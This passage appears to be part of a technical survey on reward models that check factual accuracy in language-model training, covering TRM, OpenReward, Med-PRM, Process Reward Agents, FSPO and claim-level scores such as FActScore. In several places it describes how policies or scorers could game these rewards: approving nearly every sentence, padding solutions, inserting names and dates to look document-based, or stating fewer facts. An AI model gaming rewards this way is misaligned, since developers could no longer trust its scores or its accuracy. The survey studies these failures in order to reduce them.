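A year later, Ma and colleagues developed more detailed feedback, although they did not test whether it prevents a policy from misleading people. Their Thinking-supervised Reward Model (TRM) first judges whether a sentence is faithful to the supplied documents, then explains whether it is also correct. This order is meant to stop the model from confusing faithfulness with correctness, as in the *1984* example.

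The Chinese-language data came from Tencent's search engine. They covered 2,133 queries and 8,648 answers, which a program divided into 93,322 sentences. One annotator marked each sentence as faithful or unfaithful. A second annotator received that label along with the query, documents and answer, and judged whether the sentence was true. This annotator could search the web or consult reference works, and also wrote a short reason for the verdict that began with faithfulness.

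In one example, a user asked how to calculate the penalty when a seller refuses to deliver goods. According to the retrieved document, the law required compensation of three to ten times the payment, and the answer repeated this. The annotator marked the sentence incorrect because the compensation depends on the contract or the actual loss. After training, TRM gave the sentence 1 for faithfulness and 0 for correctness, with the explanation that the law sets no such ratio.

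Other labels have less evidence behind them. One answer included the claim that 100 grams of ham sausage contain about 212 kilocalories, which no document supported. The annotator accepted the figure as reasonable and consistent with ham sausage being high in calories. Such a label indicates that the claim is plausible, and a scorer trained on it may reward other plausible claims that are false.

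Ma and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to train a 32-billion-parameter model to produce a faithfulness label, a written reason and a correctness label for each sentence. They compared it with an outcome reward model and with a process reward model trained only on the correctness labels. They also trained a version of TRM without the written reasons.

In the full dataset, 86.86% of sentences were correct, so a scorer that approved every sentence would be right most of the time. The main measure was therefore F1 on the incorrect sentences, which combines the share of incorrect sentences that the scorer flags with the share of flagged sentences that are incorrect. A second measure was how often the scorer identified the worst of about four candidate answers to a query.

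| Scorer | F1 on incorrect sentences | Worst answer identified |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 0.256 | 32.2% |
| Process reward model | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| TRM without written reasons | 0.324 | 34.8% |
| TRM | 0.338 | 36.4% |
| TRM with reinforcement learning | 0.345 | 36.9% |

The outcome model gave every sentence in an answer the same score, so its F1 is not a fair comparison. Most of TRM's improvement over the process model came from the written reasons, and adding the faithfulness label alone made little difference. All the scorers were still poor at finding errors. With an F1 of 0.345, TRM must miss many false sentences, raise many false alarms, or both. One likely reason is that the annotators could look things up, while TRM had only the supplied documents and what it had learned in training.

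### Why reinforcement learning first made the scorer worse

After supervised training, Ma and colleagues trained TRM further with GRPO. The reward for its assessment of each sentence was

reward = correctness score + 0.5 × faithfulness score

If a matching label scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, TRM gets 1.5 for judging both faithfulness and correctness accurately, and 1 for judging only correctness accurately. The reward includes faithfulness because TRM was more likely to judge correctness accurately when it had judged faithfulness accurately. It also includes a bonus for catching an incorrect sentence and a penalty for missing one.

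TRM beat the supervised version on both measures only when its reward included the bonus and penalty. With a reward for correctness alone, it became worse than the supervised version on both. Adding the faithfulness reward made it better at identifying the worst answer, but its F1 on incorrect sentences still fell during training.

Ma and colleagues give two reasons. First, judging a sentence against a document leaves less room for exploration than mathematics, where a model can find new routes to an answer, so further training can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to produce the right label. Second, most sentences in the data are correct, so a scorer can get a high reward by approving nearly everything.

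The effect of the imbalance is easy to see in a simplified calculation. Suppose TRM gets 1 for the right correctness label and 0 for the wrong one, and that a sentence has a 40% chance of being false. Calling it correct earns 0.6 on average, while calling it incorrect earns only 0.4. The best strategy is to flag a sentence only if it is more likely false than true, and few sentences will meet that standard when errors are rare and hard to recognise. Now suppose that catching an error earns an extra 1 and missing one costs 1. Flagging the same sentence earns 0.8 on average and approving it earns 0.2. With these numbers, it pays to flag any sentence with more than a 25% chance of being false. (The sizes of the bonus and penalty here are illustrative.)

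Reinforcement learning raised F1 by only 0.006 and took about 24 hours on 128 GPUs, compared with about four hours for supervised training. The gain may have been small because reinforcement learning makes TRM more sensitive to errors without giving it new knowledge.

### Training a policy with the scorer

Since a correct answer isn't always a useful one, Ma and colleagues combined TRM with a preference model, which compared each new answer with one that TRM had rated as fully correct. The reward for each sentence was

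reward = TRM's correctness score + β × preference score

The preference score was the same for every sentence in an answer, and it counted for twice as much as TRM's score. The policy, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with GRPO on 9,423 new search queries. The test used 94 difficult queries, each of which had produced at least one incorrect answer. The researchers ran a separate experiment on CRUD, a public Chinese dataset, and tested it on 100 questions. The table gives the number of answers with no incorrect sentence and the average share of correct sentences per answer:

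| Reward | Fully correct, search (of 94) | Correct sentences, search | Fully correct, CRUD (of 100) | Correct sentences, CRUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 48 | 88.8% | 66 | 90.8% |
| Preference model alone | 53 | 86.7% | 76 | 91.8% |
| TRM alone | 50 | 88.8% | 84 | 89.5% |
| Both | 59 | 91.6% | 86 | 94.9% |

On the search queries, TRM alone added two fully correct answers, fewer than the preference model alone. Combining the two models raised the number the most, from 48 to 59. The combination also produced more useful answers, winning 43 comparisons with the original model and losing 20, while TRM alone won 33 and lost 27.

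On CRUD, TRM alone produced nearly all the improvement in fully correct answers, but it lowered the average share of correct sentences. The 16 answers with errors must therefore have been much worse than before, with only about a third of their sentences correct on average. A shift to shorter answers could explain this, since a one-sentence answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong. Adding the preference model raised the average share of correct sentences to 94.9%.

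With only 94 search queries, a difference of two answers could easily be due to chance. Even the increase from 48 to 59 is about 1.6 times its standard error if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, though comparing the results query by query could be more precise. On CRUD, the increase from 66 to 86 is much clearer, at about 3.4 times its standard error, but the difference between 84 and 86 is not clear. The search results are suggestive evidence for combining the two rewards, and the CRUD results are stronger evidence that training on either TRM or the combination increases the number of fully correct answers.

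All these results depend on GPT-4.1, which graded both correctness and usefulness. For the search queries, the researchers gave it several known wrong answers to each question with the mistakes marked. These would help it recognise the same mistakes again, but it would have to rely on its own knowledge to spot new ones. It graded the CRUD answers without such notes. If GPT-4.1 and TRM make the same factual error, a policy could learn to repeat it and still receive full marks. For usefulness, GPT-4.1 compared each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie if its two verdicts differed, which reduces bias from the order but not a preference for a particular style. A stronger test would have people check the trained policy's answers using the web, as the annotators did for the training data.

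## Reward models that look up evidence before scoring

A scorer that works from memory will approve any factual error it shares with the policy, and the overlap can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that each model has 10 facts out of 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would overlap on about one fact, and the scorer could catch the other nine. Models with similar training data might instead share seven errors. Training then makes these shared errors harder to remove, because when the policy happens to give the true answer to one of those seven questions, the scorer marks it wrong and GRPO makes that answer less likely.

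Averaging the scores of several judges does not help if they all have the same fact wrong, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out. The paper also notes that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit. A retrieved document can contradict both the policy and the scorer. It isn't entirely independent of them, since both models may have read the same page in training, but a model can misremember a page that a search program reproduces exactly.

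### How a scorer uses tools

*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2023) gave a reward model access to seven tools, including calculators and search engines, and supplied 15,000 examples of their use. The responses it scored averaged only about 49 tokens. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to answers more than ten times as long.

OpenReward is a generative reward model that reads a question and two responses and chooses the better one. It first reasons briefly in writing, then picks a collection to search (Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature) and writes a query. A program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model can then search again or give its verdict. It is instructed to try a different query if a search finds nothing useful, and to judge without the evidence after two failures.

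The search doesn't necessarily decide the verdict. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how foreign influences shaped Romania's cultural identity. RM-R1, which has no tools, chose a numbered list because it was well organised. OpenReward first wrote that the other answer was more detailed. It then searched Wikipedia, found material on Slavic influences consistent with that answer, and chose it for being more detailed. Hu and colleagues present this as a success for tool use, but the search only supported a preference the model had already stated, and the model did not check the specific claims in either answer.

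### Rewarding the scorer for searching

Hu and colleagues trained OpenReward with GRPO, so the scorer needed a reward of its own:

reward = V + λ · V · S

V is 1 if the verdict matches the known preference and 0 otherwise. S is 1 if the model chose the right tool and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. A correct verdict with the right tool earns 1.5, a correct verdict without it earns 1, and a wrong verdict earns 0. S does not measure whether the tool's results were relevant or whether the verdict relied on them.

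The researchers sampled five attempts for each pair of responses. Suppose two attempts use the right tool and reach the correct verdict, one reaches it without searching, and two get it wrong. The rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.03, +1.03, +0.29, −1.18 and −1.18. Training encourages all three correct attempts and gives much more weight to the two that searched.

When Hu and colleagues removed the tool term, the model searched less, wrote shorter assessments and became less accurate. When they kept the term but applied it to wrong verdicts too, the model searched far too much, because the ungated reward can encourage searches that lead to wrong verdicts. For example, if all five verdicts on a pair are wrong and two attempts used the right tool, those two get a positive advantage. With the gate, which limits the term to correct verdicts, all five attempts get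 a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from that pair.

The size of λ mattered less. Average accuracy was 86.9% with λ at 0.5 and 89.6% with λ at 1, and the difference was not statistically significant. Neither figure matches the paper's main result of 91.3%, so small differences between its other figures may not mean much.

### Making preference pairs without annotators

To get training data, Hu and colleagues sampled a document and had a language model write a question about it. A model answered the question twice, once with the document and once without. They labelled the answer written with the document as preferred and the other as rejected. This produced more than 27,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, divided among Wikipedia topics, scientific research and medicine.

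The method is inexpensive and works for any subject with a collection of documents. It also avoids the raters' preference for assertive writing that Hosking and colleagues found. But the label records which writer had the document, and nobody checked that the preferred answer was more accurate. It may not be, because a model can misread a document or answer some questions well from memory.

### What the 91% measures

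OpenReward's 7-billion-parameter version chose the preferred answer in 91.3% of test pairs, far more often than any other scorer:

| Scorer | Wikipedia | Scientific | Medical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no tools | 75.0% | 46.0% | 33.0% | 51.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with tools | 77.0% | 48.0% | 34.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, no tools | 74.6% | 49.2% | 51.1% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with tools | 75.6% | 56.1% | 58.0% | 63.2% |
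| RM-R1 | 55.4% | 54.8% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| RM-R1, retrained on OpenReward's pairs | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenReward | 93.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 91.3% |

The strangest figure is DeepSeek-V3.1's 33% on medical questions. With 1,000 medical pairs, that is more than ten standard errors below the 50% expected from guessing. Unless many of its verdicts were unreadable, the model usually chose the answer written without the document. This may be the shared-memory problem, in which the judge favours answers that match its own memory, or the answers labelled as preferred may often have been no better. Either way, the pairs contain a strong regularity that a scorer can learn from the labels. Reversing DeepSeek's medical verdicts would give 67%, slightly more than the retrained RM-R1 achieved.

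Some of the regularity has little to do with truth. One pair in the paper concerns a method for classifying French literary texts by genre. One answer opens with a disclaimer that the provided information does not discuss the topic and that the response will rely on the model's own knowledge. The other names the 2014 research competition that set the task, although the question did not mention the competition. A scorer could use these cues to tell which answer came from the document without checking any claims in either.

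Hu and colleagues made the test pairs in the same way as the training pairs, so such cues would work equally well on both. The cues probably don't account for most of the result, because RM-R1 trained on the same pairs without tools and reached only 68.0%. But RM-R1 had also had different training beforehand, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. The search itself may still reveal which writer had the document. Each question came from a particular document, and if a search returns that document or a very similar one, the scorer can choose the answer that resembles it. This is a real use of evidence and would expose many false statements in these pairs, but it would help much less if both answers came from memory, or if both writers had the document and one misread it.

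OpenReward averaged 78.5% on two outside benchmarks, PandaLM and RewardBench. RRM-7B, a reward model of the same size without tools, averaged 78.1% despite training on far more data. Hu and colleagues point out that some competing models' training data overlaps with RewardBench, which would make OpenReward's result more impressive. But these benchmarks test general preferences, so the scores are weak evidence of how well OpenReward checks facts.

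The best direct evidence is a small human evaluation in which three volunteers with backgrounds in language processing rated 30 cases from each of the five datasets on a scale from 1 to 3. OpenReward averaged 2.83 for factuality, compared with 2.47 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.73 for RM-R1. The volunteers were not experts in medicine or most of the other subjects, and three of the five datasets were OpenReward's own. A cleaner test would give both writers the document, plant a false statement in one of the answers, and check whether the scorer finds it.

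### Selecting data instead of rewarding a policy

Hu and colleagues used OpenReward to choose between existing responses in UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with several responses each. It agreed with the known preference 75.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for RM-R1. They then trained policies on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so OpenReward did not score responses during training, as it would in reinforcement learning.

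Training on pairs chosen by OpenReward modestly improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 45.9% to 48.0% on average across TruthfulQA and two other question sets. Pairs chosen by RM-R1 brought it to 47.1%. On TriviaQA, the set that depends most directly on recalling facts, the model's score barely changed with OpenReward's pairs, going from 50.2% to 50.1%.

In DPO, the scorer doesn't score new responses from the policy during training. In online training it would, and the policy might learn to raise its score without becoming more accurate, for example by adding names and dates that make a response seem based on a document. OpenReward might catch invented details by searching for them, but the experiments don't test this.

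Other learned scorers have worked in live training, at least when they don't search. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, trained an 8-billion-parameter scorer to read everything an agent did, including its searches and their results, and give it a critique and a score from 0 to 1. They used that score in GRPO:

reward = correct answer + 0.3 × score

Compared with training on the correct answer alone, this raised accuracy from 34.0% to 36.9% on the text questions in GAIA, a test for general assistants, and from 43.5% to 45.3% on WebWalkerQA, which requires browsing. Also letting the agent use the critiques to revise its work during training raised accuracy to 43.7% and 46.2%, respectively. Because the scorer did not search for evidence itself, it could detect when an agent had ignored a search result, but not when the result was false.

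### Checking medical reasoning step by step

OpenReward gives one verdict on a pair of whole answers, while *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) uses retrieved documents to score individual steps of medical reasoning. The work was motivated by a weakness of value labels, which score a step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer. On a hard question the continuations may all fail, and then a sound first step gets a low score.

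They instead had a large model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, label each step as correct or incorrect after reading retrieved medical documents and the question's known answer. Labelling the training set cost about $20. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter scorer on these labels. It receives the documents, question and reasoning, but not the known answer, and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The whole solution gets the score of its lowest-scoring step.

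One example concerns a pregnant patient with too much amniotic fluid. The policy's first four reasoning steps were sound, but the next step listed a particular blockage of the baby's urethra as a possible cause. According to a retrieved document, this blockage leads to too little fluid. Med-PRM's scores fell sharply at that step, while a scorer trained without documents still gave it a relatively high score.

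A physician and two senior medical students labelled 180 steps from six training questions. Gemini's labels had a correlation of 0.74 with theirs on the easy questions and 0.71 on the hard ones, while value labels had correlations of 0.64 and 0.34. Six questions is a small sample, but the difference on hard questions is large. That difference can't all be due to the documents, since Gemini was also given the right answer and told to mark down any step that conflicted with it. Yun and colleagues found that direct labelling by a large model beat value labels even without documents, and that documents improved it further.

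The scorer was tested by sampling 64 solutions per question. Each answer received the total score of the solutions that reached it, and the answer with the highest total was selected. With the medical model Meerkat-8B, this method scored 80.35% on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. A single solution averaged 66.65% and majority voting reached 76.04%, so the scorer contributed 4.3 points of the 13.7-point gain over a single solution.

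Med-PRM was less useful for training. Yun and colleagues used it to select the best solutions from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, then fine-tuned the same model on them. The average accuracy of a single solution on MedQA fell slightly, from 68.8% to 67.2%. The fine-tuned model did better than the original only when Med-PRM scored 64 sampled solutions, reaching 79.2% compared with 78.2%. Yun and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning with Med-PRM.

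### Scoring steps while the model writes

Med-PRM scores finished solutions, and by then an early mistake may have spoiled all 64. Sohn, Sternal and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Agents for Steering Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning*, moved the scoring into the writing process. Their Process Reward Agent (PRA) guides a policy whose parameters stay fixed, as follows:

- The policy keeps four partial solutions and proposes 16 possible next steps for each, making 64 candidates.
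- PRA searches for documents, using the question and the last two steps as its query, and scores each candidate.
- The four candidates with the highest total scores survive, and the process repeats until they are complete.

The policy never sees the documents. They affect the answer only through PRA's choices.

With Qwen3-4B as the policy and a trained version of the same model as the scorer, the method reached 81.9% on MedQA. (The project's web page, *Process Reward Agents*, gives 80.8%, the figure from the first version of the paper.) The researchers also varied the parts of the method while keeping the policy the same:

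| Method | MedQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution | 72.7% |
| Majority vote of 64 | 74.8% |
| Majority vote of 64, with documents given to the policy | 76.7% |
| Untrained scorer guiding the writing, no search | 74.4% |
| Untrained scorer guiding the writing, with search | 76.7% |
| PRA scoring finished solutions, average of steps | 77.6% |
| PRA guiding the writing | 81.9% |

Giving an untrained scorer documents raised accuracy by 2.3 points, and training the scorer added another 5.2. Accuracy was 4.3 points lower when the same trained scorer judged solutions only after they were finished. When Sohn and colleagues scored each finished solution by its lowest step score, as Med-PRM does, accuracy was 74.3%, no better than a majority vote.

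PRA also improved models it had not trained with. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, rose from 28.4% to 54.1%. Sohn and colleagues attribute this to reasoning ability the small model already had but rarely used. The scorer may instead have supplied much of the knowledge. Choosing one of 16 continuations conveys up to four bits of information, and picking one of four exam options takes only two. A scorer that knows the answer can therefore steer a weak policy to it, and Qwen3-4B gets 72.7% on its own.

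Better answers also don't prove that the step scores are right. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of reward models that score medical reasoning step by step, notes that earlier work in this area had no dedicated test for detailed, step-level errors.

PRA would need some changes before it could serve as a training reward, because it adds up step scores that are never negative. The same design led to padded solutions in Gao and colleagues' mathematics experiments. A policy could learn to exploit this during training, which isn't a risk when the policy is fixed. *PRO-Step* (2026), a newer generative scorer, checks both the logic of each step and its support in retrieved passages. It uses its scores to build preference pairs, so its policy, like PRA's, isn't trained directly on the scores.

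### The cost of each score

PRA's accuracy requires a lot of searching. If every candidate gets its own search, a solution with eight steps takes 512 searches. For each search, the system retrieves 200 documents from each medical collection, ranks them with a second model and keeps the best 64. Sohn and colleagues compared methods using the same number of samples from the policy, but did not count these searches. Majority voting also needs no scorer, so the 81.9% result does not compare the methods at equal compute.

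To reduce the cost, they trained another version of PRA to search only when documents were likely to matter. The large model that supplied the training labels judged each step with and without documents, and the researchers measured how far its verdict moved:

shift = log-odds without documents − log-odds with documents

If the model gives a step an 80% chance of being correct without documents and 30% with them, the log-odds go from 1.39 to −0.85, a shift of 2.23. Steps with a larger shift than the median, in either direction, were labeled "search". Accuracy generally fell when the scorer searched less, but at some settings it matched, and sometimes slightly exceeded, its usual accuracy with fewer searches.

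These labels may underestimate how often PRA needs to search, because the large model was given the correct answer both times, which PRA is not, and could reject many wrong steps without reading any documents. Having the answer may also explain why documents changed the large model's verdicts less on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Sohn and colleagues attribute this smaller effect to errors that are visible without evidence.

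Looking up evidence requires many more searches when a reward model scores responses during live reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, includes an agent that answers questions by searching the web. Its judge only has to compare the final answer with a known one, but it must score 512 attempts at every training step. For that reason, the developers chose a 32-billion-parameter judge for training and kept a stronger one for evaluation. If a reward model searched once for each step of an eight-step solution, scoring 512 attempts would take 4,096 searches. If it searched once per question, as Med-PRM does, and there were eight attempts at each question, it would need 64. OpenReward compares responses in pairs, so eight responses per question would require 28 comparisons, or 1,792 for the whole batch, each with its own searches. Comparing every response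 with a single reference response would reduce this to 512 comparisons.

Searching once per question takes little compute but is less thorough. Med-PRM builds its query from the question and one randomly chosen solution, so the documents may not cover a mistake that appears only in another solution. *Med-REFL* (2025) also objects to the compute needed to train a separate step scorer. A program can sometimes check the steps instead if experts have already written exact criteria, but few factual questions have these. *Beyond Outcome Verification* used this approach to train models to assess the risk of bias in medical studies, and reports an F1 score 6.5% higher than with a reward for the outcome alone.

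### When the source is wrong

Wrong or outdated documents can still mislead a reward model that searches for evidence. OpenReward uses a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which would support a response that names Elizabeth II as the British monarch over one that names Charles III.

A scorer that instead overrules a source whenever it conflicts with memory will bring back the shared errors that searching was supposed to catch. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports failures of this kind, in which a judge's own knowledge interferes with grading against a supplied reference answer. A document's date, publisher or agreement with other sources could help a scorer decide when to trust it, but OpenReward's reward for choosing the right collection doesn't train it to judge whether the pages inside are reliable.

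Missing evidence can also lead to wrong scores. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* found that judges given only reference answers score correct answers low when the references omit them. The same can happen when a search finds nothing and the scorer treats the lack of evidence as refutation. OpenReward is instructed to stop after two failed searches, which avoids this error but leaves it relying on memory for obscure facts, where its memory is least reliable.

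The medical scorers use textbooks, clinical guidelines and other selected references, which should contain fewer errors than the open web. During training, the labelling model also has the exam answer, which helps it reject steps that draw a wrong conclusion from a bad document. The finished scorer doesn't have that answer and must rely on whatever the search returns. Hu, Yun, Sohn and their colleagues all measured accuracy with ordinary documents. Replacing some of these with false or outdated ones would show how often their scorers follow a bad source, and whether a second search corrects the mistake.

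## Scoring each factual statement in a response

A single score for a whole response rewards or penalises its true and false statements alike. In *The Hallucination Dilemma* (later published as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*), Li and Ng (2025) argue that this makes reasoning models more likely to hallucinate, meaning to present false or invented statements as fact. They propose scoring each sentence of the reasoning instead. Other researchers have since built rewards that check statements on the web or against word counts from Wikipedia.

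### Whether reasoning models hallucinate more

Li and Ng compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on three tests. In TruthfulQA and HalluQA, a Chinese test, models answered questions in their own words and another language model judged whether the answers were truthful. In the third test, part of a collection called HaluEval, models chose which of two candidate answers was correct. The reasoning models did worse on all three. The table gives scores for two of the six pairs, along with two OpenAI models that Li and Ng tested separately:

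| Model | TruthfulQA | HalluQA | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 45.2% | 51.1% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 32.0% | 38.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 6.9% | 3.1% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 53.1% | 62.6% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 62.4% | 56.0% | 70.2% |

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Four of the six reasoning models, including R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, were distilled from R1, meaning they learned to imitate its written reasoning, and had no reinforcement learning of their own. R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, but also with supervised fine-tuning that could have affected its accuracy. And o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, did better than GPT-4o on every test.

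The HaluEval scores are also odd. A model that didn't know the facts should score about 50% by guessing between the two answers, not 11.6%. Some outputs may have stopped before reaching a verdict or given it in a form the grader couldn't read. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and found incomplete outputs among R1's errors. Most of the errors came from mistakes in the intermediate reasoning. The next most common was correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. In other cases, R1 found the right answer but kept reasoning until it abandoned it.

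Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in long answers. Across six benchmarks, web searches supported an average of 44.7% of R1's factual claims, compared with 55.0% of V3's. They supported 38.3% of claims from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, compared with 51.4% from Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ-32B still gave more supported facts per answer than Qwen2.5-32B, but R1 gave fewer than V3. Chen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code neglects factual accuracy.

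*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that models generally hallucinated less after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but more after distillation alone or reinforcement learning without the supervised stage. R1 had both stages, so this conflicts with the R1 results above. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes the effect of combining the two stages as still debated. In the medical experiments with the Knowledge Index, reinforcement learning removed inaccurate facts from the reasoning even though the reward scored only the final answer. The evidence that distilled models hallucinate more is therefore stronger than the evidence that reinforcement learning increases hallucination.

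### The variance argument

Li and Ng also give a mathematical explanation. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly with probability p, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each correct response moves the model's parameters by some amount g, and each wrong response leaves them unchanged. For one sampled response, this gives

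average update = p · g

variance of the update = p(1 − p) · |g|²

Li and Ng state that the variance is extremely high when p is small. Their own formula gives the opposite result. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the policy is right half the time and only 0.0099 when it is right 1% of the time. What does grow is the noise relative to the signal:

standard deviation / size of average update = √((1 − p) / p)

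This ratio is 1 when p is 0.5, 3 when p is 0.1 and about 10 when p is 0.01. Their proof supports this weaker claim, since it describes the variance as high relative to the mean. Averaging over more responses reduces the ratio, but slowly. When p is 0.01, averaging over eight responses reduces it from about 10 to about 3.5, and about 92% of groups of eight contain no correct response. GRPO learns nothing from those groups if the only reward is for the answer.

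Noisy updates can make learning slow and unstable, but they don't explain why a model would become less truthful, since noise could remove false statements as easily as add them. Li and Ng also argue that a policy has to keep trying varied responses to find a rare correct answer, and that this variety brings more false statements. This shows why exploration is useful, but not that an answer-only reward makes a policy explore enough. Their other argument is that a policy that always gives the same wrong answer never receives a reward, so it has no reward signal to learn from. This is true and explains how an existing error can survive training, but not where new errors come from.

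The case for scoring statements doesn't depend on any of this, because an answer-only reward can reinforce a false statement whenever the final answer happens to be right, as in the Curie example.

### Checking sentences against supplied passages

Li and Ng's method, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimisation (FSPO), trains on multi-hop questions that come with relevant Wikipedia passages. A program splits the policy's reasoning into sentences, and a separate model compares each sentence with the passages. A sentence scores +1 if the passages entail it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. Remarks such as "Wait" also score 0. The reward for the response is

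reward = answer match + average sentence score

where the answer match is 1 or 0. FSPO then calculates advantages in the same way as GRPO, but reverses the sign for some sentences. If a response did better than its group's average, any sentence that the passages contradict gets a negative advantage. If a response did worse than average, any sentence that the passages entail gets a positive one.

Suppose a policy gives four responses to the question about the river in Marie Curie's birthplace. The passages say that she was born in Warsaw and that the Vistula flows through Warsaw and Kraków, and they mention no other river. This illustration gives the following advantages:

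| Reasoning and answer | Reward | Response's advantage | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Warsaw. The Vistula flows through Warsaw. Answer: Vistula | 2 | +1.39 | +1.39 | +1.39 |
| Born in Kraków. The Vistula flows through Kraków. Answer: Vistula | 1 | +0.28 | −0.28 | +0.28 |
| Born in Warsaw. The Oder flows through Warsaw. Answer: Oder | 0.5 | −0.28 | +0.28 | −0.28 |
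| Born in Paris. The Seine flows through Paris. Answer: Seine | −0.5 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.39 |

The reversal discourages the false sentence about Kraków, which an answer-only reward would have encouraged, and encourages the true sentence about Warsaw in a response with the wrong answer. But the size of each adjustment still comes from the whole response, so the false birthplace "Kraków" gets −0.28 while the equally false "Paris" gets −1.39. The true statement about the Seine also gets −1.39, because the passages don't mention it and it keeps its response's advantage.

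Li and Ng argue that the sentence scores also help a policy stop always giving the same wrong answer. This works if the reasoning varies, because responses with fewer contradicted sentences then score higher. If every response repeats the same false sentences, all the advantages are zero, so reversing their signs has no effect.

The researchers trained three models on 2,000 multi-hop questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems, with ordinary GRPO for the mathematics. Scores rose on every test:

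| Model | TruthfulQA | HalluQA | HaluEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 38.2% | 39.5% | 48.0% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 58.4% | 52.0% | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 36.7% | 32.0% | 38.4% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after | 54.0% | 50.0% | 64.7% | 74.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | 26.4% | 12.2% | 36.7% | 33.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after | 41.1% | 42.0% | 67.1% | 68.3% |

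Ordinary training on 8,000 mathematics problems would probably have produced much of the improvement in mathematics. All three models also scored below 50% on HaluEval before training, so some of the improvement there may come from learning to give a readable verdict.

A better test of the method compared FSPO with two simpler versions of GRPO on the first Qwen model. One used only the answer reward, and the other added the average sentence score but did not reverse any advantages. FSPO did best on both MATH-500 and HaluEval. Since all three versions could teach the model to give a readable verdict, this is reasonable evidence that the reversal helps. FSPO's responses were about as long as those from answer-only training, so the model did not become more factual just by writing less. HaluEval scores improved as the factual training data grew to 2,000 multi-hop questions but were weaker with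 4,000 or 8,000, and at 8,000 the mathematics scores fell too.

Other researchers got smaller gains. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, retrained FSPO on four models to compare it with their own method. With Li and Ng's main settings, average accuracy on five sets of factual questions rose by less than one point on three models and did not change on the fourth. With Fan and colleagues' own settings, it rose by 0.7 to 3.7 points. They did not fully replicate the original experiment, since they used different training questions, left out the mathematics and trained only a small set of added parameters. Still, the results suggest that FSPO's gains depend heavily on the setup.

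### Splitting sentences into claims

FSPO gives each sentence one score, even if the sentence is partly true. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1868 and won two Nobel Prizes" has the wrong year but is otherwise right. *FActScore* (2023) handles such cases by splitting a response into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The Curie sentence contains three: she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1868, and she won two Nobel Prizes. A checker compares each with a source such as Wikipedia:

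FActScore = supported atomic facts / all atomic facts

The Curie sentence scores 2/3. A model's overall score is the average over the prompts it responds to, so refusals don't count against it. *FActScore* warns that a model may get a higher score by abstaining often or stating fewer facts, because the score measures precision but not recall, the share of relevant facts that a response includes.

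*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the measure: whether a source supports a fact is beyond debate, all facts are equally important, and the information in the source doesn't conflict or overlap. The second assumption would be particularly risky in a training reward. An incorrect drug dose would lower a response's score no more than an incorrect publication date, and a policy could offset either error by adding trivial facts.

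FActScore also tries to check everything, including advice and opinions that no source could confirm. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025) defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place or relation are needed to identify it, and that reliable outside sources can confirm or refute. Human evaluators found VeriScore's claims more sensible than those from competing methods across eight writing tasks.

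VeriScore sends each claim to a search engine as a query, and a language model judges whether the results support it. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes how the measure then balances precision against recall. Precision, P, is the share of claims with support. Recall, R, compares the number of supported claims with K, the median number across different models' responses to the same kind of question. The final score is

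F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If K is 20, a response with a single supported claim has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.05, so its F1 is about 0.10. A response with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.75 on precision, recall and F1. Very short answers therefore score poorly, but the scores depend on K. Chen and colleagues call K semi-arbitrary because it is the typical number of claims, which isn't the number a complete answer needs.

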